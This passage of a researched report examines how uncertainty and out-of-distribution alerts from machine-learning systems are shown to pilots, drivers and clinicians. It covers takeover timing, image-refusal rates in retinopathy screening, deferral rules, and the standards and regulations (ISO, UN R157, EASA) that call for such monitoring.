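The evidence on uncertainty displays in cockpits is older, but it includes a closely relevant simulator study that John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006. They studied a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the thirty instructor pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the rest also saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

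The pilots who saw the updated confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it turned out to be wrong. They could use the moving indicator to decide whether to follow the aid on a particular approach, which an overall reliability figure does not allow. As in the fog experiment, the indicator is useful only if the aid's confidence falls when the aid is wrong, and the softmax examples showed that a neural network's confidence may not.

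Pilots should find such information easier to use than drivers do, because they train for failures, a second pilot can often fly while the first diagnoses the problem, and most phases of flight allow more than 4 seconds to respond. A display that works for an instructor pilot may therefore give an ordinary driver too much information.

### False alarms and misses

Researchers distinguish two responses to an alerting system: compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means assuming all is well when the system is silent. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance.

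A 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting its silence) are not entirely separate. Thirty-two students tracked a target while an imperfect automated aid helped them watch another system for faults. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. People who learn that an alarm is often wrong apparently stop trusting its silence too.

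This loss of belief after repeated false alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect, does not always appear. Wickens and other colleagues later examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Although 45% were false, the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

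The controllers could check each alert against the traffic on their screens, which may explain the difference. A driver can check a fog alert by looking through the windscreen, but an alert that an image is statistically unusual gives the driver nothing to check, so even a correct one can feel like a false alarm. If only 1 flag in 54 is correct, as in the earlier calculation, drivers will soon have good reason to ignore them all.

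Misses are harder to learn from because the person may never find out about them. If the system fails to warn about a patch of fog and nothing is in the way, the drive goes just as it would if no warning had been needed. Even when drivers do notice a failure, it may not keep them watchful for long. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that trust in a simulated Level 3 car fell immediately after the automation failed and then returned fully to its earlier level.

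### Do graded alerts help?

A graded system uses more than one threshold. In the earlier calculation, only 950 of the 50,900 flags among a million inputs were correct. Suppose a second, stricter threshold flags half of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and 1 in 10,000 of the familiar ones. It would produce about 600 flags, 500 of them correct. The car could respond to the weaker flags by slowing slightly or changing a quiet display, and sound an alert only for the stronger ones.

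This makes the audible alert believable, but half of the unfamiliar inputs would never trigger it, and a driver who takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong would miss them. Grading therefore works only if the car can respond usefully to the weaker flags by itself.

Some evidence suggests that people can use the extra levels. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and his colleagues tested alarms whose colour or spoken wording showed how likely a problem was. The alarms could help people divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to their load. In the fog experiment, drivers with the heartbeat gave trust ratings and solved tablet tasks at rates that both changed step by step across the four levels of visibility, not just at the worst one.

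Alerts can also escalate over time. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let people recline and sleep. Its takeover request began with a red steering-wheel symbol, a tone and a spoken message that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous after 25, and at 30 seconds the car came to a standstill. A schedule like this suits a planned handover on a clear road. In the lorry example, the car would have crashed before the second tone. (A later section covers the takeover times that laws require.)

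### What the alert should tell the person

| Content | What the person can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "System uncertain" | Look up and watch more closely | The person may not know what to look for |
| Cause, such as "dense fog" | Check it against the scene and anticipate what comes next | An OOD detector may not be able to supply it |
| Affected function, such as "steering" | Prepare to use that control | More information to monitor |
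| Action, such as "brake" | Respond immediately | Bad advice can cause a crash |

When an alert comes well ahead of a hazard, the most useful thing to add seems to be its cause. Jansen and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues in which messages that gave a reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to more trust and safer driving than messages that only described what the car was doing. Jansen and colleagues also cite evidence that people need to be able to check what a display shows, and that they trust it less when it shows things that are not there.

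Many OOD detectors cannot identify what caused a warning. A check on image contrast can support a message about fog, but a large distance from the training features could be due to fog, a dirty lens or an overturned lorry. In that case, it would be more honest to display "Camera view unreliable" than to guess the cause.

There is less evidence that naming the affected function helps. In a simulator study, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2022) showed drivers the uncertainty of separate functions (*Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*). This helped less experienced drivers most with takeovers, but the extra workload limited the gain.

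When a driver or pilot has only seconds to respond, the warning should give the required action first. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study on real roads by Volvo researchers Rydström, Mullaart and Novakazi, recommends clear guidance on what the driver has to do, and signals that do not startle. But the advice should not depend on the perception that is now in doubt. The system can safely display "Take over" whatever the cameras see, but "Change lanes to the right" is safe only if the right lane is clear, which the system may have misjudged.

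Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, tested whether messages should appear all at once or in stages. The staged display showed the request to take over first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the recommended manoeuvre after 3. The 21 participants looked around less with the staged display and found it easier to use, especially when its symbols did not pulse or move. However, they only watched videos and never took over, and they may have looked around less because there was less to look at. In the lorry example, the recommended manoeuvre would appear with one second left.

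The evidence is stronger on how to deliver an urgent alert. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with sound or vibration than with a visual request alone. Few studies made that comparison directly, but in the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the studies, sound and vibration were also both associated with faster takeovers, while visual warnings had no significant effect. Tesla went against this evidence when it removed the chime from its visibility alert. Tesla also changed the colour, but none of the driving experiments here isolates the effect of colour.

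A warning sound should be distinct but not alarming, and designers should use it only when the driver has to act. For earlier, milder warnings, a quiet display of the cause is a reasonable choice, though the evidence comes from a few small experiments.

### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Simulators are the only ethical way to stage many of these emergencies, but participants can't get hurt in them and usually know that the experiment is about automation that will need their help. Participants in the fog experiment practised for 30 to 40 minutes beforehand, including several emergency manoeuvres. Wang and colleagues gave every driver a practice silent failure before the six test failures.

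Such preparation probably makes people faster than they would be in their own cars, since a second takeover is on average one second faster than the first. But fear of a real crash could make people faster on the road. Liang and colleagues found that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that one study had gathered from four vehicle manufacturers. These times may not be typical of ordinary owners if the manufacturers' drivers were professionals already watching for trouble.

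A more serious problem for OOD alerts is that the experiments are short. A participant may meet one failure in 20 minutes, while an owner might meet one in several years, after hundreds of false alarms or none at all. No simulator session reproduces either history. Wang and Zhou's recordings come from ordinary driving, but they contain no comparison of alert designs. To find out whether a detector's alerts prevent crashes, a manufacturer would have to vary the alerts across real cars and follow the drivers for months.

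Rydström and colleagues concluded that drivers need to take back control from an automated car repeatedly before they can do it easily. Airline pilots practise handling failures in simulators throughout their careers, but a car owner may get their first takeover request at motorway speed.

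## What can clinicians do with a flag on an image?

Clinicians usually have far more time than drivers or pilots to respond to a flag, although in surgical video an unclear picture can matter within seconds. A nurse who photographs the back of a patient's eye can take another picture within a minute, and a radiologist can set the automatic result aside and read the scan unaided. Clinicians can also ask a colleague for a second opinion or refer the patient to a specialist, which may take days or weeks. Choosing the step that suits the flag is difficult because each one takes somebody's time or requires travel.

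Most of the field evidence comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness without early treatment. Clinics photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and software grades the images for disease or flags them as ungradable.

### Poor quality, low confidence and unfamiliarity

An image-quality flag means the picture is too blurred, dark or obstructed to grade. A low-confidence flag means the software rates two answers, such as mild and moderate disease, as about equally likely. An unfamiliarity flag means the image is unlike the training data, even if it is sharp and the software's confidence is high.

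| Flag | Example | Most useful next step | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | A dark photograph taken through a small pupil | Retake it, with eye drops to widen the pupil if necessary | A second opinion on the same image |
| Low confidence | A sharp image on the border between two grades | Have a clinician read it | A retake with the same camera |
| Unfamiliarity | A sharp scan from a new type of scanner | Disregard the automatic answer and read the scan unaided | A retake on the same scanner |

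The message "cannot assess" leaves the clinician to guess why the image was flagged. Even a correct quality flag can be ambiguous, because cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, blurs a retinal photograph much as bad focus does. A patient with cataract needs an eye examination, and retaking the photograph may only waste time.

If the operator of the retinal screening system IDx-DR cannot capture three images of sufficient quality, the system recommends drops to widen the pupil. In the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), cataract led to more attempts and more use of drops, but operators still obtained good enough images in 96.1% of cases.

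### The Thai clinics

The best-known account of how refusals affect a clinic is now dated, since it describes an early version of Google's retinopathy system in Thailand around 2019. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics during regular visits over eight months, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy.

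Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Before the software was introduced, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches. Beede and colleagues report that results typically came back within one to two weeks, while MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to ten weeks. The software could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes.

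Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject anything below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

At first, the study's rules required every patient with an ungradable image to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. They sometimes wasted time retaking or editing pictures. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time, cost and travel an on-the-spot referral could involve.

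Slow internet connections added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening* reports that the clinics saw 30 to 200 patients per screening day. With 200 patients and one image per eye, uploading the images one after another would take 6.7 to 10 hours, not counting retakes.

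*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside patients' medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. This reduced unnecessary travel without requiring a better detector.

The original rule had a medical reason. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) notes that clinics typically refer patients with ungradable images because about half of these patients have significant eye disease. A nurse may correctly see no retinopathy in a blurred image but overlook the cause of the blur. It is also hard to tell how many refusals were mistaken, since people disagree about which images are gradable. In the same study, human readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable.

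### What later deployments report

The accuracy study in Thailand covered 7,651 patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports that 31.5% of them were referred for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that 8% to 39% of images in that study were rejected. Google has nevertheless continued in Thailand. Its country director, Jackie Wang (2025), announced a plan with the company Perceptra for about a million screenings over ten years.

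A much larger deployment in India had a similar refusal rate. Google's system has screened more than 600,000 people there. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. The software marked 20.9% of them ungradable for retinopathy, while a panel of ophthalmologists marked 13.1% ungradable. Operators tried up to three photographs per eye, then used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed. The clinics referred patients if either eye was still ungradable.

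The higher rate was partly deliberate, because the developers had set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis. Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle adjust this threshold. The system did well on the images it graded, and the clinics referred every patient in the sample who had severe disease.

Elsewhere the rates vary widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of deployments, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable. In one study it covers, the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

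### Poor images that raise no flag

Some systems flag too few images. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), the software flagged none of the images from general practice as poor, whereas human controllers judged 18.6% of them ungradable. Human graders had found retinopathy in four of the 62 cases excluded for poor images, and the software had missed it in two of those four. The numbers are tiny, but a quality flag should prevent silent failures like these.

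*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports a similar problem at an Indian public clinic. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataract, but the software flagged only four eyes, none with cataract. A patient whose cataract goes unflagged may get a result from an image that a human grader would have rejected, and may miss a referral for the cataract.

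A quality check is also a poor test of whether an image is unfamiliar. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested an algorithm developed on hospital photographs, taken by experts through widened pupils, on pictures that field workers took with handheld cameras during house-to-house visits, without drops to widen the pupils. The algorithm recognised 65% of the ungradable eyes, and about four in ten of its "ungradable" labels were wrong. It identified only 63% of the eyes with disease that needed a referral. A sharp handheld picture can pass a quality check and still differ from everything in the training data, so a programme that changes its cameras also needs a check for unfamiliar images or a new accuracy test.

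### When to defer

Deferral means handing a case to a person instead of giving an automatic answer. The simplest rule defers whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A better rule also takes account of how well the clinician would do on the same image:

defer if (chance that the model is wrong) > (chance that the clinician is wrong) + c,

where c is the cost of one clinician's reading as a fraction of the cost of one error. If c is 0.05, twenty readings cost as much as one error. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 images.

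| Type of image | Number | Model wrong | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 1% | 3% |
| Sharp but borderline | 150 | 20% | 8% |
| Badly blurred | 50 | 40% | 44% |

The model and the clinician would each make 58 errors working alone. The rule defers only the borderline images, because 20% is more than 8% plus 5%. This leaves 40 errors and takes 150 readings. A confidence threshold that also deferred the blurred images would take 200 readings and leave 42 errors, because the clinician reads those images no better than the model. The blurred images need to be retaken. If all 50 new photographs were clear and went back to the model, the total would fall to about 20 errors.

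In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, a system that learns such a rule from past cases. It uses the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis in each case to work out at which scores clinicians were more reliable than the model. On stored cases from British breast screening, where two people normally read each scan and settle disagreements by arbitration, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

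Those results come from replaying old decisions. In live use, clinicians would know they were seeing mostly difficult cases, which might change how they read them. CoDoC also relies on the model's score, so it cannot defer an unfamiliar image that gets a confident score, such as the chest X-ray with an apple in it. An OOD detector would have to catch that image before it reaches CoDoC.

Two studies with results published in 2025 tested related rules in working breast-screening programmes. In Germany, Nora Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women. The software labelled a scan normal only when it was confident, warned radiologists when they had judged a highly suspicious scan normal, and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the two groups may have differed. The Swedish MASAI trial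 randomly assigned about 106,000 women to software-guided reading or ordinary double reading. In the software group, one radiologist read the scans scored as low-risk and two read the high-risk ones. This cut reading work by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. These are the strongest results for letting software direct clinicians' attention, but neither study tested a flag for unfamiliar images.

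Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 past screening visits in London. Under the proposed rule, a person would grade every visit in which the software finds disease, cannot assess an image or fails technically. The other visits would not need human grading. *Retinal Physician* calculates that, across England, the best system would remove 77% of visits from human grading and the worst 26%.

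The saving is safe only if the software flags images it cannot grade. The published percentages imply that human graders called about 5,600 of the London visits ungradable, and that the MONA system gave a negative result for nearly two thirds of these, compared with about 4% for the EyeArt system. But EyeArt would have sent 40% of patients without referable disease to a human grader, compared with 13.5% for MONA. Some of the negative results on ungradable visits may have been correct, and in earlier British evaluations people rechecked a sample of negatives. Even so, a programme that chose its software by workload alone could choose the system that most often gives unreadable images a negative result.

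### What clinicians do with a confidence value

Deferral rules determine who reads an image. Many products instead show the clinician the model's answer and a confidence score, and the few experiments on this approach have had discouraging results.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a web-based experiment in which 28 healthcare professionals made breast cancer decisions with AI advice. When the system showed high confidence scores, participants trusted it more, but they relied on its advice too much and their diagnoses became less accurate. Low scores had roughly the effect a designer would want, because participants trusted and agreed with the system less, but they also took longer over each diagnosis. The study compared results before and after each change to the system (an interrupted time series), so practice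 or fatigue may explain part of the differences.

An uncertainty score does not always make people cautious enough. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The experiment did not include a comparison without the score, so we can't tell whether or how the score affected agreement. The experts then saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. In four responses to one type of case, the explanation made them more confident in the prediction because it matched their own doubts.

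*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes showing advice only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. Clinicians have to check every suggestion, so fewer, more reliable ones would save them work. This makes sense if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. But clinicians would then see only high-confidence advice, the kind that led to over-reliance in the breast cancer experiment. On unfamiliar images, the softmax value can be high even when the answer is wrong, so the threshold would let through advice that it should block.

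Neither experiment showed clinicians a flag marking an image as unlike the training data, and controlled studies of such a flag are hard to find. A useful study would show clinicians unfamiliar images under three conditions: the model's answer alone, the answer with a flag, and the flag without the answer. It would have to include images the model got right, because withholding answers also withholds correct ones. Until someone runs such a study, withholding the answer seems safer for unfamiliar images, since clinicians may find it hard to ignore a wrong answer once they have seen it.

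### Who pays for a refusal

Under the English proposal, a human grader would spend a few minutes on a refused image, and the patient might never know. In Thailand and India, a refusal often meant that the patient had to travel. The same false alarm rate can therefore be acceptable in one health service and harmful in another.

Developers may have little reason to reduce refusals if they report accuracy only on the images their software accepts. Suppose 100 people have the disease. The software refuses to grade images from 20 of them and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased people it detects, is 95% on graded images but 76% if refusals count as misses. If the clinic refers all 20 and half of them attend, the programme finds 86 of the 100. When *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) included patients without usable images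 in its calculations, both sensitivity and specificity fell significantly.

Refusals are also more common for some patients than others. In the Indian sample, the software classed 32.5% of images from people over 60 as ungradable, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouding in the eye and pupils that do not widen fully may explain this. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that photographs from nine primary care sites in a Philadelphia study were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. Screening in primary care is meant to reach people who do not visit eye clinics, so these people are also the most likely to have their images refused.

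The evidence on ethnicity is less consistent. *Retinograd-AI*, a quality checker for a different kind of retinal image, rated 67.7% of images from Asian and mixed-ethnicity patients as gradable, compared with 80.2% of images from White patients. All the patients had inherited eye diseases, and the share of gradable images ranged from 27% to 93% depending on the gene, so differences in disease may explain part of the gap. Among patients without referable disease in the London data, EyeArt gave a positive result to 48% of Black patients and 36% of White patients, while another system, DRISTi, gave one to 38% and 54%. These positives combine refusals with wrongly suspected disease, but they show that the direction of the difference can depend on the product. A clinic therefore has to measure refusals by group for the system it uses.

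Age is easier to act on. A clinic that expects to refuse a third of its patients over 60 could use drops to widen their pupils before the first photograph, as the English programme does for everyone. The drops can trigger acute glaucoma, but did so in only two of the 6,760 people aged 55 and over in a Dutch study.

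## Which standards and laws call for such flags, and how exact are they?

None of the standards and laws described here sets a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate for an OOD detector. Several require a system to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, but they let the developer decide how often it may fail to do so. One also specifies what must happen afterwards, with timing to the second.

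The documents differ in legal force. A regulation binds anyone who wants to sell the product in the places the regulation covers. A technical standard is voluntary, though a court or a customer may treat compliance as evidence that the company took proper care. Guidance describes what a regulator expects to see, and a company can usually propose another way to meet those expectations.

The standards and laws also differ in what the system has to monitor. Most concern limits of use, such as weather, speed and type of road. A mattress on a dry motorway at noon may be unlike anything in the training data, but these rules would not require a flag for it because the conditions are within those limits.

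### Voluntary standards for cars

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a working camera that cannot see through glare. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them, and it requires developers to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios. The unknown scenarios overlap with out-of-distribution inputs, but a scenario counts as unknown if engineers have not thought of it, whether or not it appears in the training data. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable remaining risk.

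ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It contains few firm limits because, according to its introduction, applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. It focuses instead on how to build a safety argument for a particular project, with clauses on designing thresholds, the role of numerical targets, technical safety measures during operation, and collecting data from cars in use.

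ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so an OOD detector that relies on a trained network needs its own safety requirements and evidence, like the network it monitors. The document does not cover hazard analysis, which is done for the whole vehicle. The BSI example starts from the number of stop signs a car may acceptably miss, and that number has to come from the hazard analysis.

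ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is produced faster than a full international standard and is more provisional. ISO already lists it as due for revision. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for automated driving systems, has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems.

UL 4600 is an American standard, written mainly by Philip Koopman, that was first published in 2020 and is now in its third edition. It lists topics that a vehicle's safety case must address, including how the vehicle recognises that it has left its ODD. Independent assessors check whether the safety case is complete and well supported, but the standard deliberately sets no pass mark for performance on the road.

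### Ten seconds after detection

UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them, which include the EU members, Britain and Japan. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, a Level 3 function that lets the driver stop watching the road. The maximum speed it allows rose from 60 to 130 km/h in January 2023. It uses the term "transition demand" for a takeover request and prescribes the sequence in detail.

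| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, with a sound, a vibration or both |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning and include a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |

The car has to keep driving safely in the meantime, though it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once after a severe failure. These rules fit the evidence on takeover well. They add sound or vibration, to which drivers respond sooner, and ten seconds exceeds the average time that studies recommended. A silent yellow icon like the one Tesla adopted for degraded visibility would not qualify as a transition demand. (Regulation 157 does not cover FSD, which is a Level 2 system.)

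The regulation's timing starts only when the system detects a reason to hand control to the driver. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as a sudden bank of fog, the request must come as soon as the system detects it. The regulation does not limit how long the system may take to detect such an event or how often it may miss one.

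For speeds up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. A car at 60 km/h covers 46 metres in under three seconds and 167 metres in ten, so it cannot rely on the driver to avoid an obstacle that appears at the edge of that range and must brake by itself. With one second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 40 metres to stop, which is only slightly less than the required range.

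Fog can cut the detection range below the declared value, and the regulation separately requires the system to be able to detect conditions that reduce its range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, blocking activation or handing back control. This is the closest that road rules which already apply come to requiring a visibility monitor. The manufacturer describes its strategy and the approval authority assesses it, but the regulation sets no visibility threshold or permitted miss rate.

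### Driver assistance and driverless cars

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. Manufacturers must declare the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions it is designed for, and explain them to drivers. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must tell the driver. The regulation's most exact figures concern driver monitoring. For example, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for about five seconds, but the regulation sets no similar time limit for detecting a blinded camera.

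The United States does not apply either regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards. One of these, FMVSS 127 from 2024, requires automatic emergency braking systems to detect malfunctions, including degraded performance caused solely by a blocked sensor, and to alert the driver with a warning light. Manufacturers have until 2029 to comply, and the standard does not cover driver assistance such as FSD. NHTSA can act on such systems if it finds a safety defect, so it asked Tesla for its thresholds and error counts only after crashes had occurred.

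For driverless cars, UN negotiators have drafted two global texts, one under the same treaty as Regulation 157 and the other under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. The drafts require manufacturers to have a safety management system, a safety case and a programme for monitoring cars in service. The driving system must recognise when the conditions of its ODD no longer hold and should anticipate foreseeable exits from the ODD. The UN forum scheduled its vote for June 2026. A regulation adopted then would normally take effect about six months later, so it would impose no duties before 2027. The benchmark in the drafts is a competent and careful human driver, which is hard to convert into a miss rate.

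The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such a vehicle to market. This figure covers the whole vehicle. The manufacturer decides how much of it to allot to undetected unfamiliar inputs, then calculates a miss rate from that share.

### EASA's monitoring objectives

The most explicit request for an OOD detector comes from aviation. EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) lists objectives for companies seeking approval of systems that assist people or work with them. Seven of the objectives concern monitoring and what the user learns from it.

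| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of the level of confidence in the output |
| EXP-05 | The ability to "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within specified performance boundaries |
| EXP-07 | A check that outputs stay within the specified level of confidence |
| EXP-08 | A record of what these three checks found |
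| EXP-18 | Training and instructions on handling the results of the monitoring |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, so that users can take "appropriate corrective action in a timely manner" |

EXP-05 goes further than the road regulations because it applies to inputs "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". For example, a landing system's training images might include low sun, wet runways and light haze, but never all three together. A range check would accept an approach with all three because each is within its limits, but a distribution check should detect the unusual combination.

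A distribution describes many inputs, and EASA does not specify in this objective whether the monitor has to judge each image or watch for gradual change over many flights. Elsewhere in the paper, it gives drift in the input distribution as an example of what manufacturers might find in recorded data. Both kinds of monitoring are worthwhile, but drift that engineers discover after a month comes too late to warn a pilot during a landing.

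The objectives contain no error rates. The applicant specifies the boundaries and the level of confidence, and "timely" is not defined in seconds. EASA discusses timing in general terms, asking for short explanations in urgent situations and accepting that some explanations may have to wait until afterwards. This agrees with the advice from driving research to put the required action first.

How much a pilot should be told also depends on what the system does. EASA expects existing flight-deck rules to be enough for explanations from systems in its simplest category, Level 1A, such as a display that points out other aircraft. New guidance on explanations begins with systems that help the pilot make decisions. But Cima and colleagues' ratings showed that a silent failure of a traffic display can be hazardous, so even the simplest systems may need a good warning.

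### Showing that an aircraft system complies

EASA also wants evidence that the training and test data leave no unsafe gaps within the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach the agency suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into small cells and check that each contains enough data. The number of cells grows very fast as conditions are added. Ten conditions, each split into five bands, produce 5¹⁰ cells, so even one image per cell would require nearly 10 million images. Many combinations will be impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to justify leaving them out.

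*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the way to meet EASA's objectives an open question, because the agency specifies neither the tools nor the processes. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy EXP-05 with quite different detectors, one checking brightness and altitude and the other comparing the network's features with those of its training images.

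EASA describes the Concept Paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but it can still have practical force because the agency may refer to it in the conditions it sets for a particular certification project. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA will at first accept no machine-learning components at the two highest levels of design assurance, which aviation normally reserves for parts whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also will not lower the required level merely because the network is one part of a larger system. An aid whose silent failure is hazardous would therefore probably have to wait for approval, whatever detector accompanied it.

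In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, a use chosen for its low risk. The company described the network's operational design domain (ODD), training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this approach bottom-up. It lets the regulator learn from a real product, but it gives the next applicant no standard for a monitor to look up.

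### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that apply to aviation in general, and EASA links them to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, meant to connect these specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic.

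In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposals address how systems behave on data from outside their intended operational domain. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article that an AI system at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) may stop giving answers or produce made-up ones "without disclosing this to the end user". A duty to monitor the ODD therefore helps only if the pilot also learns the result.

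The proposal does use numbers for hazards. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation site, applicants sort hazards into five classes by severity and express their likelihood per operational hour, with "extremely improbable" meaning less than once in a billion hours. Severity and likelihood together determine how much assurance the system needs. The summary also lists exclusions, including systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service. As with the EU's figure for driverless vehicles, an applicant would have to derive a miss rate from the hazard. Comments closed in February 2026, and EASA still described the document as a proposal in September.

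In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds more AI techniques and extends the framework to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, one option is remote oversight, where a person steps in only when the system alerts them. Another is a separate oversight system that replaces the human monitor.

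Both options rely more on the monitor. A pilot flying the approach can notice a bad runway position without an alert, but a remote supervisor of several aircraft mostly cannot. If the second option relies on automatic oversight to recognise unfamiliar situations, Cima and colleagues' objection to relying on a monitor for that also applies.

The same summary describes a proposed "net safety benefit", under which a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. The idea is reasonable, since refusing a useful warning system can also lead to deaths. But a monitor's benefit is particularly hard to demonstrate because it depends on encounters that are rare in ordinary flights.

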